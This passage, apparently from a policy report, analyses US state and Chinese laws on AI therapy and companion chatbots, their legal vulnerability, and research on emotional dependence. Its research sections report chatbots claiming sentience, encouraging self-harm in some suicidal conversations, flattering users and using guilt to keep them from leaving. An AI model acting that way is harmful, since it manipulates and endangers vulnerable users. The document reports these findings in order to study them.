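The Illinois act may be open to challenge because it bars AI from therapeutic communication with a clinic's clients, and defines that communication partly by what the words express, such as reassurance or empathy. After Chiles, Illinois can't avoid scrutiny by labelling those words a service. Before the decision, an AEI commentary suggested that the ruling might offer a roadmap for challenging the Illinois ban. *SCOTUS to Colorado*, from the technology trade group NetChoice, now reads the ruling as protecting expression far beyond counselling. By July, litigants had already begun to use it, according to *How Litigants Are Testing Conversion Therapy Ruling's Scope* (Graves, Weinstein and Hedlin, 2026).

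The best plaintiff would probably be a psychologist who wants to give a client version C, the app that a clinic supplies between sessions, rather than a software company. Like Chiles, she would hold a licence, her client would want the help, and a state agency could punish her for providing it.

On the other hand, the Illinois act bans AI therapists regardless of the opinions they express, which puts it in the category that Kagan set aside. Whether a chatbot's output counts as speech is also unresolved. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, accepted that Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive speech, but wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech at that stage. The parties settled, so that court never answered the question on a full record.

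The most useful later decision, the Third Circuit's *MacDonald v. President of the New Jersey State Board of Medical Examiners* (August 31, 2026), is about doctors. Two physicians from other states wanted to advise New Jersey patients by video without a New Jersey licence. The federal appeals court agreed that medical advice is speech and that the licensing rule depends on its content. It still declined to apply strict scrutiny, the test that most laws fail, because states have licensed medicine for well over a century, a practice that goes back at least to 1518 in England. The rule would survive even intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

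MacDonald helps Pennsylvania, whose case is about a fake psychiatrist and a medical licence. It helps Illinois less because it relies on the history of medicine, and the licensing of counsellors is only about fifty years old, according to the Supreme Court. The burden in MacDonald was also slight, since the doctors could get a New Jersey licence for about $550 after a wait of some three months, whereas a chatbot can't get a licence at all.

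States can also draw on *Brokamp v. James*, a 2023 decision in which a different federal appeals court, the Second Circuit, upheld New York's licensing of mental health counsellors. The court treated the licensing rule as content-neutral because it depended on a conversation's therapeutic purpose, not its subject. Illinois also defines therapy by purpose. Vermont is in the Second Circuit, so its law may be easier to defend than other states' laws, but *Brokamp* predates *Chiles*, and it is unclear how much of its reasoning still holds.

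Critics of Chiles fear that states will lose control over professionals more broadly. A contributor to SCOTUSblog asked whether a state could still forbid therapists to advise patients to commit suicide. Gorsuch's answer was that malpractice law remains, because it requires proof that a breach of duty caused an injury. If courts applied that reasoning to AI, states would find it easier to make someone pay after harm occurs than to ban the conversation beforehand.

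The laws differ a lot in how vulnerable they are to legal challenge. Bans on posing as a licensed professional, such as those in California and Tennessee, should be safest, because free-speech law has never fully protected fraud and states have long been able to punish misleading advertising. Utah's requirement that chatbots disclose that they are AI is nearly as safe, because courts are lenient about requiring companies to state plain facts. The Illinois limits on supervised chatbots look weakest, because they have no exception for research or FDA-cleared products, which makes it hard to argue that the act restricts no more speech than necessary.

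Under either form of heightened scrutiny, a state also needs more than a plausible concern to justify its law. If Illinois defended its act as a protection against dependence on chatbots, it would have to show that such dependence is a real harm and that requiring a licensed human helps prevent it.

### The federal push against state AI laws

In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, aimed at state AI laws that the administration considers burdensome. It directed the attorney general to create a task force to sue states, the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome laws, and federal agencies to consider withholding some funds from states that have them. It also called for a draft federal law that would override conflicting state laws. The Justice Department set up the task force in January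 2026.

An executive order can't cancel a state statute; only an act of Congress, a valid federal rule or a court ruling can. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Supporters then tried and failed to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill, shortly before the president signed the order.

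State legislatures don't seem to have been deterred. Six of the eight therapy laws described earlier, all but those of Illinois and Nevada, passed in 2026. Republican and Democratic attorneys general have also worked together against Character.AI, which makes it harder to present state enforcement as partisan.

Under the order, the draft statute must not override state laws on child safety, data-centre infrastructure (with some qualifications) or a state government's own use of AI. Professional licensing isn't on this list of exceptions, although the order leaves room to add other topics. The exceptions apply only to the proposed legislation, so they don't prevent the task force from suing over a child-safety law. If Congress followed this outline, California's new protections for minors who use companion chatbots would probably stand, but the Illinois act, which mainly protects adults, might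 not.

Much would depend on how Congress defined an AI law. The 2025 moratorium exempted laws that treated AI like everything else, and a similar exemption would protect Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act, which doesn't mention AI. Illinois could argue that its main ban only restates the rule that therapy requires a licence, but it couldn't make that argument for its four limits on clinicians, which apply only to AI.

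Without a new statute, the task force would have to rely on existing law. One ground named in the order is that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, but MacDonald suggests that this argument would be weak against therapy laws. The court in MacDonald rejected the same argument from doctors because New Jersey treated local and out-of-state doctors alike and because states have traditionally regulated medicine. Illinois likewise applies its ban to start-ups from both Chicago and California, and only when they offer therapy to the public in Illinois.

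The order particularly opposes state laws that force AI models to alter truthful outputs. That objection doesn't apply to the rules on false credentials, which stop chatbots from saying false things, such as claiming to hold a Pennsylvania medical licence.

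## How strong is the evidence that people become dependent on chatbots?

States may need evidence of dependence to defend their AI therapy laws in court. Experiments show that people become more attached to a chatbot when it has a warm manner, and that people who give up AI for two weeks spend more time with others. The evidence that many users struggle to stop is much weaker. Most of the worrying findings about heavy users come from surveys, and lonely people may simply use chatbots more. Researchers also know very little about dependence on products built for therapy, which the new laws restrict most.

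### How researchers measure dependence

Hours of use are easy to count but are weak evidence of dependence by themselves. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) cites research finding that deeply involved players of online games fared better than lonely people who played casually.

Questionnaires measure dependence more directly. Fang and colleagues used one scale for emotional dependence, which covers distress at being apart from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it, and another for problematic use, meaning excessive and compulsive use with bad consequences. Both scales rely on people noticing and admitting their own habits.

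Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, looked for signs of withdrawal. Each week they asked participants how sad they felt when their conversations with a chatbot ended. After a month they offered participants extra time to say goodbye to it, and 44% accepted, some probably just to be polite. People who had talked with the chatbot for a month had about twice the odds of saying goodbye as people who had talked with it once, but the researchers hadn't assigned people to those two groups at random.

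For displacement, the cleanest test is to take the chatbot away from some users at random and see what they do instead.

None of these measures amounts to a diagnosis. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues of 12 studies of chatbots and robots. The reviewers concluded that the studies did not show a behavioural addiction, which would require a loss of control, neglect of other priorities or continued use despite harm. Turning to a chatbot for reassurance doesn't meet that standard by itself. The review covers work only up to 2025 and isn't exhaustive. Its standard is also stricter than a regulator needs, because people can withdraw from their families without meeting any clinical criterion for addiction.

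### The MIT and OpenAI study

Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their choice.

People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent and more prone to problematic use, and they socialised less. These associations were modest. The regression coefficient, which estimates how much a score changes with daily use, was largest for emotional dependence, at 0.10. It was 0.03 for loneliness, 0.04 for problematic use and −0.05 for socialising. Most participants were light users. The average was 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user spent about 28 minutes. After the first week, average emotional dependence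 was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

Participants chose how long to talk, so the results on time can't show that longer use causes dependence. The researchers did control the format and the topic, and those results are less alarming. At the same level of use, people who used voice were less dependent than people who typed. But voice also led people to talk for longer, so adjusting for use weakens the comparison.

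In one trial, people who discussed personal topics with a chatbot became slightly lonelier but less dependent than people who could choose their topics. In a trial by Kirk and colleagues, emotional conversations instead raised reliance by about 9 points on a 100-point scale compared with conversations about politics. The comparison groups may explain the difference, because people who choose their topics can also talk about their feelings.

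Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did socialising. Every participant used a chatbot, so the study can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change. Fang and colleagues suggest that holidays or the season might have caused them.

### Do chatbots cause loneliness, or do lonely people choose them?

Heavy use of social chatbots and loneliness seem to increase each other. *Do AI companions make loneliness worse?* (Moen, 2026) summarises a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in which heavier use predicted more loneliness, and loneliness predicted more use.

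*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used it intensively at the start tended to still do so at follow-up. More intensive users at follow-up spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. But the study measured chatbot use and in-person contact in the same follow-up survey, so it can't show which changed first. Nearly two-thirds of the original group had dropped out by then. Of those who remained, 108, or about a quarter, had stopped using Character.AI.

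Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, come closest to settling whether AI use displaces time with other people. They randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The two-week group became less lonely, met more people in person and spent more time socialising. They were still less lonely two weeks after they started using AI again.

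About 84% of these participants used AI most often for productivity rather than company. During the break, some of them asked other people for help with tasks they would normally have given to AI. So a chatbot can displace human contact even if its user isn't attached to it. Therapy laws don't cover the work assistants that had this effect. However, the participants knew which group they were in, and some may have made a point of going out. People who couldn't bear two weeks without AI probably didn't volunteer, so the experiment is weak evidence of how hard it is to stop.

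To test the effects of a chatbot's manner, Kirk and colleagues adjusted the internal workings of an open model, Llama 3.1, to make it warmer or colder. The warm versions showed emotion, shared things about themselves and behaved as though invested in the user. The researchers then had 2,028 British adults each talk with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

People who had a warm version of the chatbot were about 6 points out of 100 sadder when conversations ended than people who had a cold version, and their interest in having an AI companion in future was higher by a similar margin. But they enjoyed the chatbot less over time, and the gap between the warm and cold versions' ratings for engagement fell from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 in the twentieth. Wanting something more while liking it less is a mild form of a pattern that researchers associate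 with gambling and drugs. The two groups did not differ in mental health or social life.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot that agreed with users to a neutral one in a three-week trial with 1,364 American adults. Users of the agreeable chatbot were less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale against 5.70 for users of the neutral one, but they spent as much time with other people as before.

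| Study | People and length | Result that random assignment supports | Result that self-selection could explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981, four weeks | Less dependence with voice than text, at equal use | Heavier users are lonelier and more dependent |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028, four weeks | Warm chatbots raise attachment but don't change wellbeing | More people say goodbye after a month than after one conversation |
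| Zhao and colleagues | 625, two weeks | Giving up AI reduces loneliness and increases contact | None of the main results |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364, three weeks | Flattery lowers satisfaction with other people | None of the main results |
| Zhang and colleagues | 439 after 12 months | None | Sustained users see fewer people and feel worse |

### How many users are affected?

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, such as an exclusive attachment at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026) report in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* that ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly visitors, so OpenAI's estimate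 implies about 1.2 million people a week.

The figure could be too high or too low. OpenAI warns that such conversations are so rare that small changes in method can shift the estimate a lot, and that a system that catches most of them will also flag some harmless ones. Its clinical experts agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time on whether ChatGPT's replies were acceptable. But the company can only see what people type, and the woman who no longer calls her sister might never mention it. The percentage is also based on all ChatGPT users, including people who only want recipes, so the rate among people who use it for emotional support is probably much higher.

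Kirk and colleagues' trial gives a far larger figure. It classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because they came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. For every 23 people who talked with a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, about one extra person showed this pattern. When the warm chatbot also discussed emotional topics, there was about one extra case for every 11 people. But these ratios imply that about a fifth of the people who talked with a deliberately cold chatbot also showed the pattern. It therefore probably reflects a good deal besides dependence, which makes the extra cases more informative than the 23%.

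The evidence suggests that severe reliance affects a small percentage of users and that milder effects are more common. The total number of people affected could still be large because so many people use chatbots. Kirk and colleagues found that 33% of their British participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, and 4% did so daily.

### The most severe cases

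In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 19 people whose chatbot use had ended badly. They obtained 391,562 messages from users or their families, many of them through a support group. An AI model labelled the messages, and in a sample the researchers checked, its labels matched those of the human majority 78% of the time.

All 19 users had formed a bond with the chatbot and treated it as a person. The chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient in 21% of its messages. Some users exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. Several feared that a company would erase their chatbot, and developed rituals and coded messages to preserve its personality between sessions. This fear is close to a fear of withdrawal. Users disclosed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested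 outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10%. One user died by suicide.

The logs are evidence of what can happen, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does, because Moore and colleagues looked only at people who reported harm and excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions. They also had no official diagnoses and no comparison group. Heavy use may have contributed to the delusions, or a developing illness may have led to the heavy use.

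### Why chatbots can be hard to leave

One plausible explanation for dependence is that a chatbot is always available. A friend eventually gets tired or goes to bed, but nothing in the software brings a conversation to a natural end. The people whom Vecchione and colleagues interviewed mostly began with tasks such as planning or schoolwork and drifted into personal subjects, often without noticing. Some preferred the chatbot because they didn't want to tire their friends with the same complaints, and one felt judged by any human listener, even a kind one. Zhao and colleagues' results also fit this explanation, since people turned to each other when AI was unavailable. But none of these trials restricted a chatbot's hours, so nobody has isolated the effect of constant availability.

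The evidence on flattery is stronger. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments in which people who received flattering advice trusted the chatbot more, were more likely to say they would return and were less willing to repair a conflict with another person. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, one agreeable, one neutral and one that challenged them. Of these people, 54.6% wanted to continue with the agreeable one, mainly because it seemed to understand them and was easy to talk to. After three weeks, users of the agreeable chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family.

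These effects may be weaker in newer models. Ibrahim and colleagues used GPT-4o, as did the MIT and OpenAI team, and it produced 81% of the chats in the delusion study. OpenAI reports that clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable replies from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult conversations about emotional reliance. Better replies don't prove that users are less reliant, and Moore and colleagues still found flattery and delusional content in the GPT-5 chats they examined.

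Memory seems to matter less than persona. Kirk and colleagues gave some participants a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. These participants noticed the difference, but it had almost no effect on their attachment. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, people felt increasingly understood by a chatbot that forgot everything after each session. Warmth had much clearer effects. These results support the American Psychological Association's request for less human-like chatbots more than its request for chatbots with less memory. Attachment peaked at moderate warmth and fell when the chatbot gushed. Kirk and colleagues estimate that typical 2025 models were already fairly close to that peak.

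Companies also have commercial reasons to keep people talking. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit of six major companion apps, five of which used emotional manipulation when users tried to leave. Their characters made users feel guilty, hinted at what users would miss by leaving, or described physically holding them back. In an experiment with the general public, these tactics significantly increased engagement. This is the most direct evidence that some companion apps work against users who want to stop.

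A company could produce a similar result unintentionally. Developers typically train models on people's preferences in single conversations, where warm chatbots have their greatest advantage. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale.

### Studies that found relief or no harm

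Chatbots can also make people less lonely, at least briefly. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, 2024) found that talking with an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking with another person, and that the relief recurred in a longitudinal study. Dolan describes a survey of students who used Replika, in which 90% reported loneliness and 90% reported moderate to high support from the chatbot. This is weaker evidence than the experiments because students who found Replika useless had probably stopped using it before the survey.

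Longer trials tend to find neither relief nor serious harm. SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes an experiment led by Ruo-Ning Li of the University of British Columbia with nearly 300 first-year students. For two weeks, some students texted a randomly chosen fellow student, some talked with a very supportive chatbot and some wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did about as well as the journal.

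These findings differ partly because the studies took measurements at different times. De Freitas measured relief around conversations, while Li and colleagues measured loneliness after two weeks, when the comfort of any single chat would have worn off. In a single trial, Kirk and colleagues found that people felt better right after talking with a warm chatbot, but this effect shrank over the month and their overall wellbeing didn't improve. The results also depend on the comparison. Talking with a chatbot is better than having nobody to talk to but worse than talking with a willing stranger, so whether using one leaves a person worse off depends on what they could have done instead.

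The trials also lasted only two to four weeks, and in most of them participants were asked to chat for a few minutes a day on a schedule. The results therefore can't rule out harm to someone who chooses to talk with a chatbot for hours every night for a year.

### People with diagnosed conditions and products built for therapy

Therapy laws are mainly meant to protect people with mental health conditions, but most of the trials recruited from the general public, so the evidence about patients is mostly indirect. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatrists' case notes that identified 38 patients whose mental health a chatbot may have harmed. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but it inferred this from their messages and doesn't know their diagnoses.

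Personal traits and past chatbot use predict some of the risk. In the MIT and OpenAI study, people who become attached to others more easily were lonelier after four weeks, and people who had used companion chatbots before were more emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. Dolan cites a separate study in which people who worry about rejection reported more problematic use. These findings are associations, and anxiety about rejection isn't a diagnosis. Ibrahim and colleagues, by contrast, found that flattery affected people with strong social networks about as much as people with weak ones. A law that protects only patients would therefore miss many of the people affected.

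Clinicians have particular reason to worry about chatbot dependence in people with obsessive-compulsive disorder or anxiety. Vecchione and colleagues cite theoretical arguments that general-purpose chatbots may reinforce the habit of seeking reassurance. A person with obsessive-compulsive disorder might ask twenty times in one night whether she locked the door. Therapists usually teach such patients to tolerate the doubt, but a chatbot may answer every time. These arguments are a good reason to run a trial, but they aren't evidence of how often chatbots reinforce the habit.

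For products built for therapy, most of the evidence concerns symptoms. Kwesi and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of more than 35 studies that found moderate to large improvements in depression and distress among users of mental health chatbots. Vecchione and colleagues caution that company employees ran several of the early trials, and that the results don't apply to general-purpose chatbots, which were not designed or tested as treatment.

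None of the dependence studies above tested a product built for therapy, and Kirk and colleagues say their conclusions apply only to general-purpose AI that people use for support. Lawmakers therefore have evidence of benefit for the products they restrict most, while the evidence of attachment and displacement comes mainly from products that therapy laws barely cover. Trials of AI therapy won't fill this gap unless researchers also measure dependence, even if clinicians monitor the trials.

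That would require better measures. Kirk and colleagues count feeling understood, sharing personal information and acting on the chatbot's advice as signs of attachment. Therapists hope for all three, and a strong bond between therapist and client is one of the better predictors of recovery. A client who did well with version C, the app a clinic supplies between sessions, could get a similar score to a user of version A who was becoming isolated. To tell them apart, researchers would have to follow both after treatment ended and see whether they could stop using the app and whom they turned to instead.

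## Which laws address dependence directly?

Some laws regulate how a chatbot behaves without requiring a clinician. New York and California already have such laws for companion chatbots, and similar laws take effect in Washington and Oregon on January 1, 2027. For adults, these laws mostly address suicide and chatbots being mistaken for humans. Their rules against techniques that keep people talking protect only minors. Since July 2026, China has gone further by requiring companies to respond when a user of any age shows signs of excessive dependence.

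### Notices and suicide protocols in New York and California

New York's law on AI companions, Article 47 of the General Business Law, took effect on November 5, 2025, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). It requires companies to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and self-harm and for referring the user to a crisis service. Companies must also tell users that they aren't communicating with a human, at the start of a conversation (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours while it continues.

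*New York Senate Bill S3008C* (AGORA, 2025) contains no rule on breaks or on techniques that prolong use. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day from a company that breaks this law, and the money goes to a suicide prevention fund. The law gives users no right to sue.

New York's definition is easy to design around. It covers software designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. Because the software must do all three, a company could stop its chatbot from asking unprompted questions such as "How are you feeling tonight?" and argue that the law no longer applies, even though users could still talk to it for as long as they wanted.

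California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs" (LegiScan, *Companion chatbots*, 2025). ChatGPT probably qualifies, since many people already use it for support and the act excludes only bots with narrow uses, such as customer service or productivity.

SB 243 sets few requirements for protecting adults. A company must disclose that its chatbot is AI only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled, and it must maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the chatbot is AI. It must also take measures against sexual content and remind the minor to take a break at least every three hours. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per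 violation, whichever is greater.

From July 1, 2027, companies must report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they referred users to crisis services and what protocols they use. The act limits the report to those subjects, so the state won't learn from it how long people talk or how many have tried to stop.

SB 243 was the milder of two bills that reached Governor Newsom in October 2025. He vetoed the other, AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots from children unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of certain harmful conduct, because he feared that it could become a total ban for minors. Lima-Strong (2025) reports in *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* that Common Sense Media and the Tech Oversight Project had already withdrawn their support for SB 243, arguing that negotiations had weakened it. Two technology trade groups came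 to support SB 243 as the alternative to AB 1064.

### Bans on techniques that prolong use

Washington's HB 2225 requires companies to notify users that a chatbot is AI, even if nobody would be misled. Every user must see the notice at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours after that, and minors must see it every hour. The company must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human. The law does not require reminders to take a break.

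The act goes beyond notices in its list of "manipulative engagement techniques". According to the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), companies must take reasonable measures to keep chatbots from:

- prompting a minor to return for emotional support or companionship;
- praising a minor excessively to foster attachment or prolong use;
- feigning distress, loneliness or guilt when a minor wants to leave, cut down or delete the account;
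- promoting isolation from family and friends, or exclusive reliance on the chatbot;
- presenting purchases as necessary to keep the relationship going.

The list matches the findings on attachment well, but it applies only if the company knows the user is a minor or aims the chatbot at minors. One witness asked legislators to extend the ban to everyone because "many adults are vulnerable too", according to The Nexus of Privacy's *HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments*. Legislators didn't do so, although the act's own findings mention emotional dependency, mainly as a danger to minors.

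Oregon's SB 1546 uses New York's three-part definition, which makes it narrower than the laws in California and Washington, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart Chatbot Laws* (2026). It also protects minors when a company has "reason to believe" they are under 18, so the company can't ignore obvious signs of age. For these users, the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires a break reminder every three hours. It also tells companies to prevent rewards or affirmations meant to maximise time in the app, and pleas from the chatbot when a user tries to leave.

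Oregon has the most developed suicide protocol of the four states. If a user of any age keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral, the company must have a further response ready, based on clinical best practice and expertise. Clinicians may help design that response, but none has to join the conversation. Washington's act expressly allows "automated or human-mediated responses".

Users can sue in both states. Oregon sets a minimum of $1,000 per violation. In Washington, a court can award actual damages and as much as triple them, with a cap of $25,000, according to Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law*.

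| Law | Notice that the chatbot is AI | Breaks and time | Techniques that prolong use | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Article 47 | All users, daily and every three hours | None | None | November 5, 2025 |
| California, SB 243 | If users would be misled; always for known minors | Reminder every three hours for known minors | None | January 1, 2026 |
| China, Interim Measures | All users, and again on signs of dependence | Reminder every two hours for all users | Banned for all users | July 15, 2026 |
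| Washington, HB 2225 | All users, every three hours; minors, hourly | None | Restricted for minors | January 1, 2027 |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | If users would be misled; always for minors | Reminder every three hours for minors | Restricted for minors | January 1, 2027 |
| California, SB 1119 | Children, periodically | One hour a session and two hours a day for children | Restricted for children | Mostly July 1, 2027 |

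Other states have passed related laws. Orrick lists general acts on conversational AI in Nebraska and Idaho, both effective on July 1, 2027, and Rhode Island's law on companion chatbots takes effect in January. New Hampshire's 2025 law prohibits online services, including chatbots, from encouraging a child to imminently engage in self-harm, drug use, sexual conduct or violence, according to MultiState's *States Have AI Chatbots in Their Crosshairs* (2026).

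### California's second law for children

Newsom signed SB 1119, or Adam's Law, on September 10, 2026. The law is named for Adam Raine, a California teenager who died in 2025 after what its sponsors call coaching by ChatGPT. The Senate passed the bill 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*.

The act is the only one of these state laws to set fixed time limits. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a chatbot must by default end a child's session after one hour and limit the child to two hours a day. It must also turn off push notifications and, with some exceptions for users aged 16 and over, its memory of earlier conversations. Only a parent can change these settings, and they stay in place if the child has no linked parent account.

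Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from flattering a child excessively, discouraging breaks, simulating romantic interest, claiming to be conscious or "encouraging reliance on the companion chatbot for emotional support". Washington's rule on reliance is narrower, covering only outputs designed to promote exclusive reliance or similar "inappropriate emotional dependence".

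The chatbot may not attempt to diagnose or treat a child's mental health unless it is designed for that purpose and the FDA regulates it as a medical device. Version A of the example app, the wellness coach, might break this rule by leading a 15-year-old through CBT exercises for anxiety.

If the company finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide, it must either notify a linked parent, unless that would endanger the child, or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. The act doesn't require anyone on the company's staff to read the conversation.

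Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, a company must assess the risks to children and reduce them. An independent auditor must check the company's compliance by January 1, 2029, or before launch for products released later, and every two years after that. The auditor's report must document how the company tested whether its protections work. These reports could provide the first real evidence of whether some of these measures work. However, the state must keep any full report it obtains confidential, and the public will see only a high-level summary.

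The audit rule also exempts companies with gross revenue under $500 million until 2032. That probably excludes most dedicated companion apps, since the buyer of Character.AI bid just over $32 million for the whole platform. The first audits will mostly cover general-purpose chatbots from large companies.

SB 1119 contains two versions of its audit section, and which one applies depends on AB 1405, a separate law on AI auditing. WilmerHale lists AB 1405 among the year's enacted bills, so the version that should apply omits the other version's detailed rules on the auditor's independence and its requirement for a signature under penalty of perjury.

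If a company breaks the rules on crises, safeguards, default settings, notices or harmful outputs and a child suffers actual harm as a result, the child can sue, or a parent can sue on the child's behalf. An earlier version of the bill would have allowed punitive damages and imposed a general duty not to expose minors to unreasonable risk (CalMatters, 2026). The final act allows actual damages and legal fees, and emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious emotional distress.

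That threshold is better suited to the aftermath of a crisis than to dependence. A boy who has stopped seeing his friends and talks contentedly to a chatbot for two hours a night may show no distress until someone takes it away. Public prosecutors don't have to prove distress, and they can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

California's SB 1119 deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, including the three-hour break reminder. It sets no later date for the deletion, which should therefore take effect on January 1, 2027. The new limits and reminders don't start until July 1, so it seems that for six months neither law will require chatbots to remind children to take breaks.

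### China's rules on dependence

Five Chinese agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services* on April 10, 2026. The measures cover services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction, including care, companionship and support. They exclude work assistants, customer service and similar tools without such interaction. They took effect on July 15 (Economic Information Daily, *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect*, 2026).

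Earlier Chinese AI rules dealt mainly with online content, and Singer and Sheehan (2026) saw the draft of these measures as a significant expansion because it focused on addiction and psychological harm. Article 8 forbids companies from catering excessively to users in ways that induce emotional dependence or addiction and damage their real relationships. Article 10 forbids them from making the replacement of social contact a goal of their service. Together, these articles address both parts of dependence, difficulty stopping and the displacement of other people, and they protect adults as well as children.

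Under Article 18, a company that finds a user showing signs of excessive dependence or addiction must use a pop-up or something equally noticeable to remind the user that AI is producing the replies. After every two hours of continuous use, it must also remind users to watch their time. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes both reminders as duties towards users who show signs of dependence. In the full Japanese translation by the law firm シティユーワ法律事務所, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), the two-hour reminder is a separate rule that applies to everyone.

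The measures don't define excessive dependence, and the duty in Article 18 starts only when a company notices it, which gives companies some reason not to look. Other articles reduce that incentive. They require companies to be able to warn users about excessive dependence, and the safety assessments that companies file with provincial authorities must cover how long people use the service.

The remedy is also weak. If a company concludes that someone can't stop using its chatbot, it has to show her a pop-up about AI, which she almost certainly knows about already. Article 18 doesn't require the company to shorten her sessions, suggest other support or have a person contact her.

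Article 19 requires companies to let users quit through an on-screen control, a voice command or a typed keyword. When a user quits, the company must stop the service promptly and may not continue the conversation to keep them there.

China's December 2025 draft required companies to escalate suicide cases to a human operator, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* The final Article 13 dropped that requirement. If a user is clearly in a life-threatening state, the company must intervene with suitable help and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact, whose details Article 12 requires it to collect at registration. The text doesn't specify whether a person or software must provide the help, so a company could apparently automate its entire response.

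Minors get much stricter protection. Companies may not offer them virtual partners or virtual family members, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for any other human-like service. A special mode for minors must offer time limits, and parents must be able to see a summary of use. The measures also require guidance and clear risk warnings for elderly users, but they have no special category for adults with mental health conditions. The Chinese journal article *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) criticises using a single criterion for vulnerability and proposes adding a person's mental condition.

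China's maximum fine is 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000, and applies only when a violation has harmed someone's life or health. New York could seek the same amount after two days of violations. Chinese authorities can also take the stronger step of ordering a company to stop the service, and app stores must refuse or remove apps that haven't completed their safety assessments. The law firm Latham & Watkins thinks the measures probably don't apply to companies based abroad.

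辛 (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compares the Chinese draft with the New York and California laws. 辛 argues that American law lets adults decide how close they get to a chatbot and intervenes only in extremes such as suicide, whereas China treats users as vulnerable and protects their real relationships. The contrast is accurate for adults but less so for American children, now that Washington, Oregon and California have restricted what chatbots may do to keep them talking.

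### The federal GUARD and CHAT bills

Two US Senate bills from autumn 2025 would restrict minors' use of AI companions nationwide. As introduced, the GUARD Act would require companies to verify users' ages and ban AI companions for minors. The CHAT Act would let minors use them only with a parent's consent. Both would also require regular notices that the chatbot is AI.

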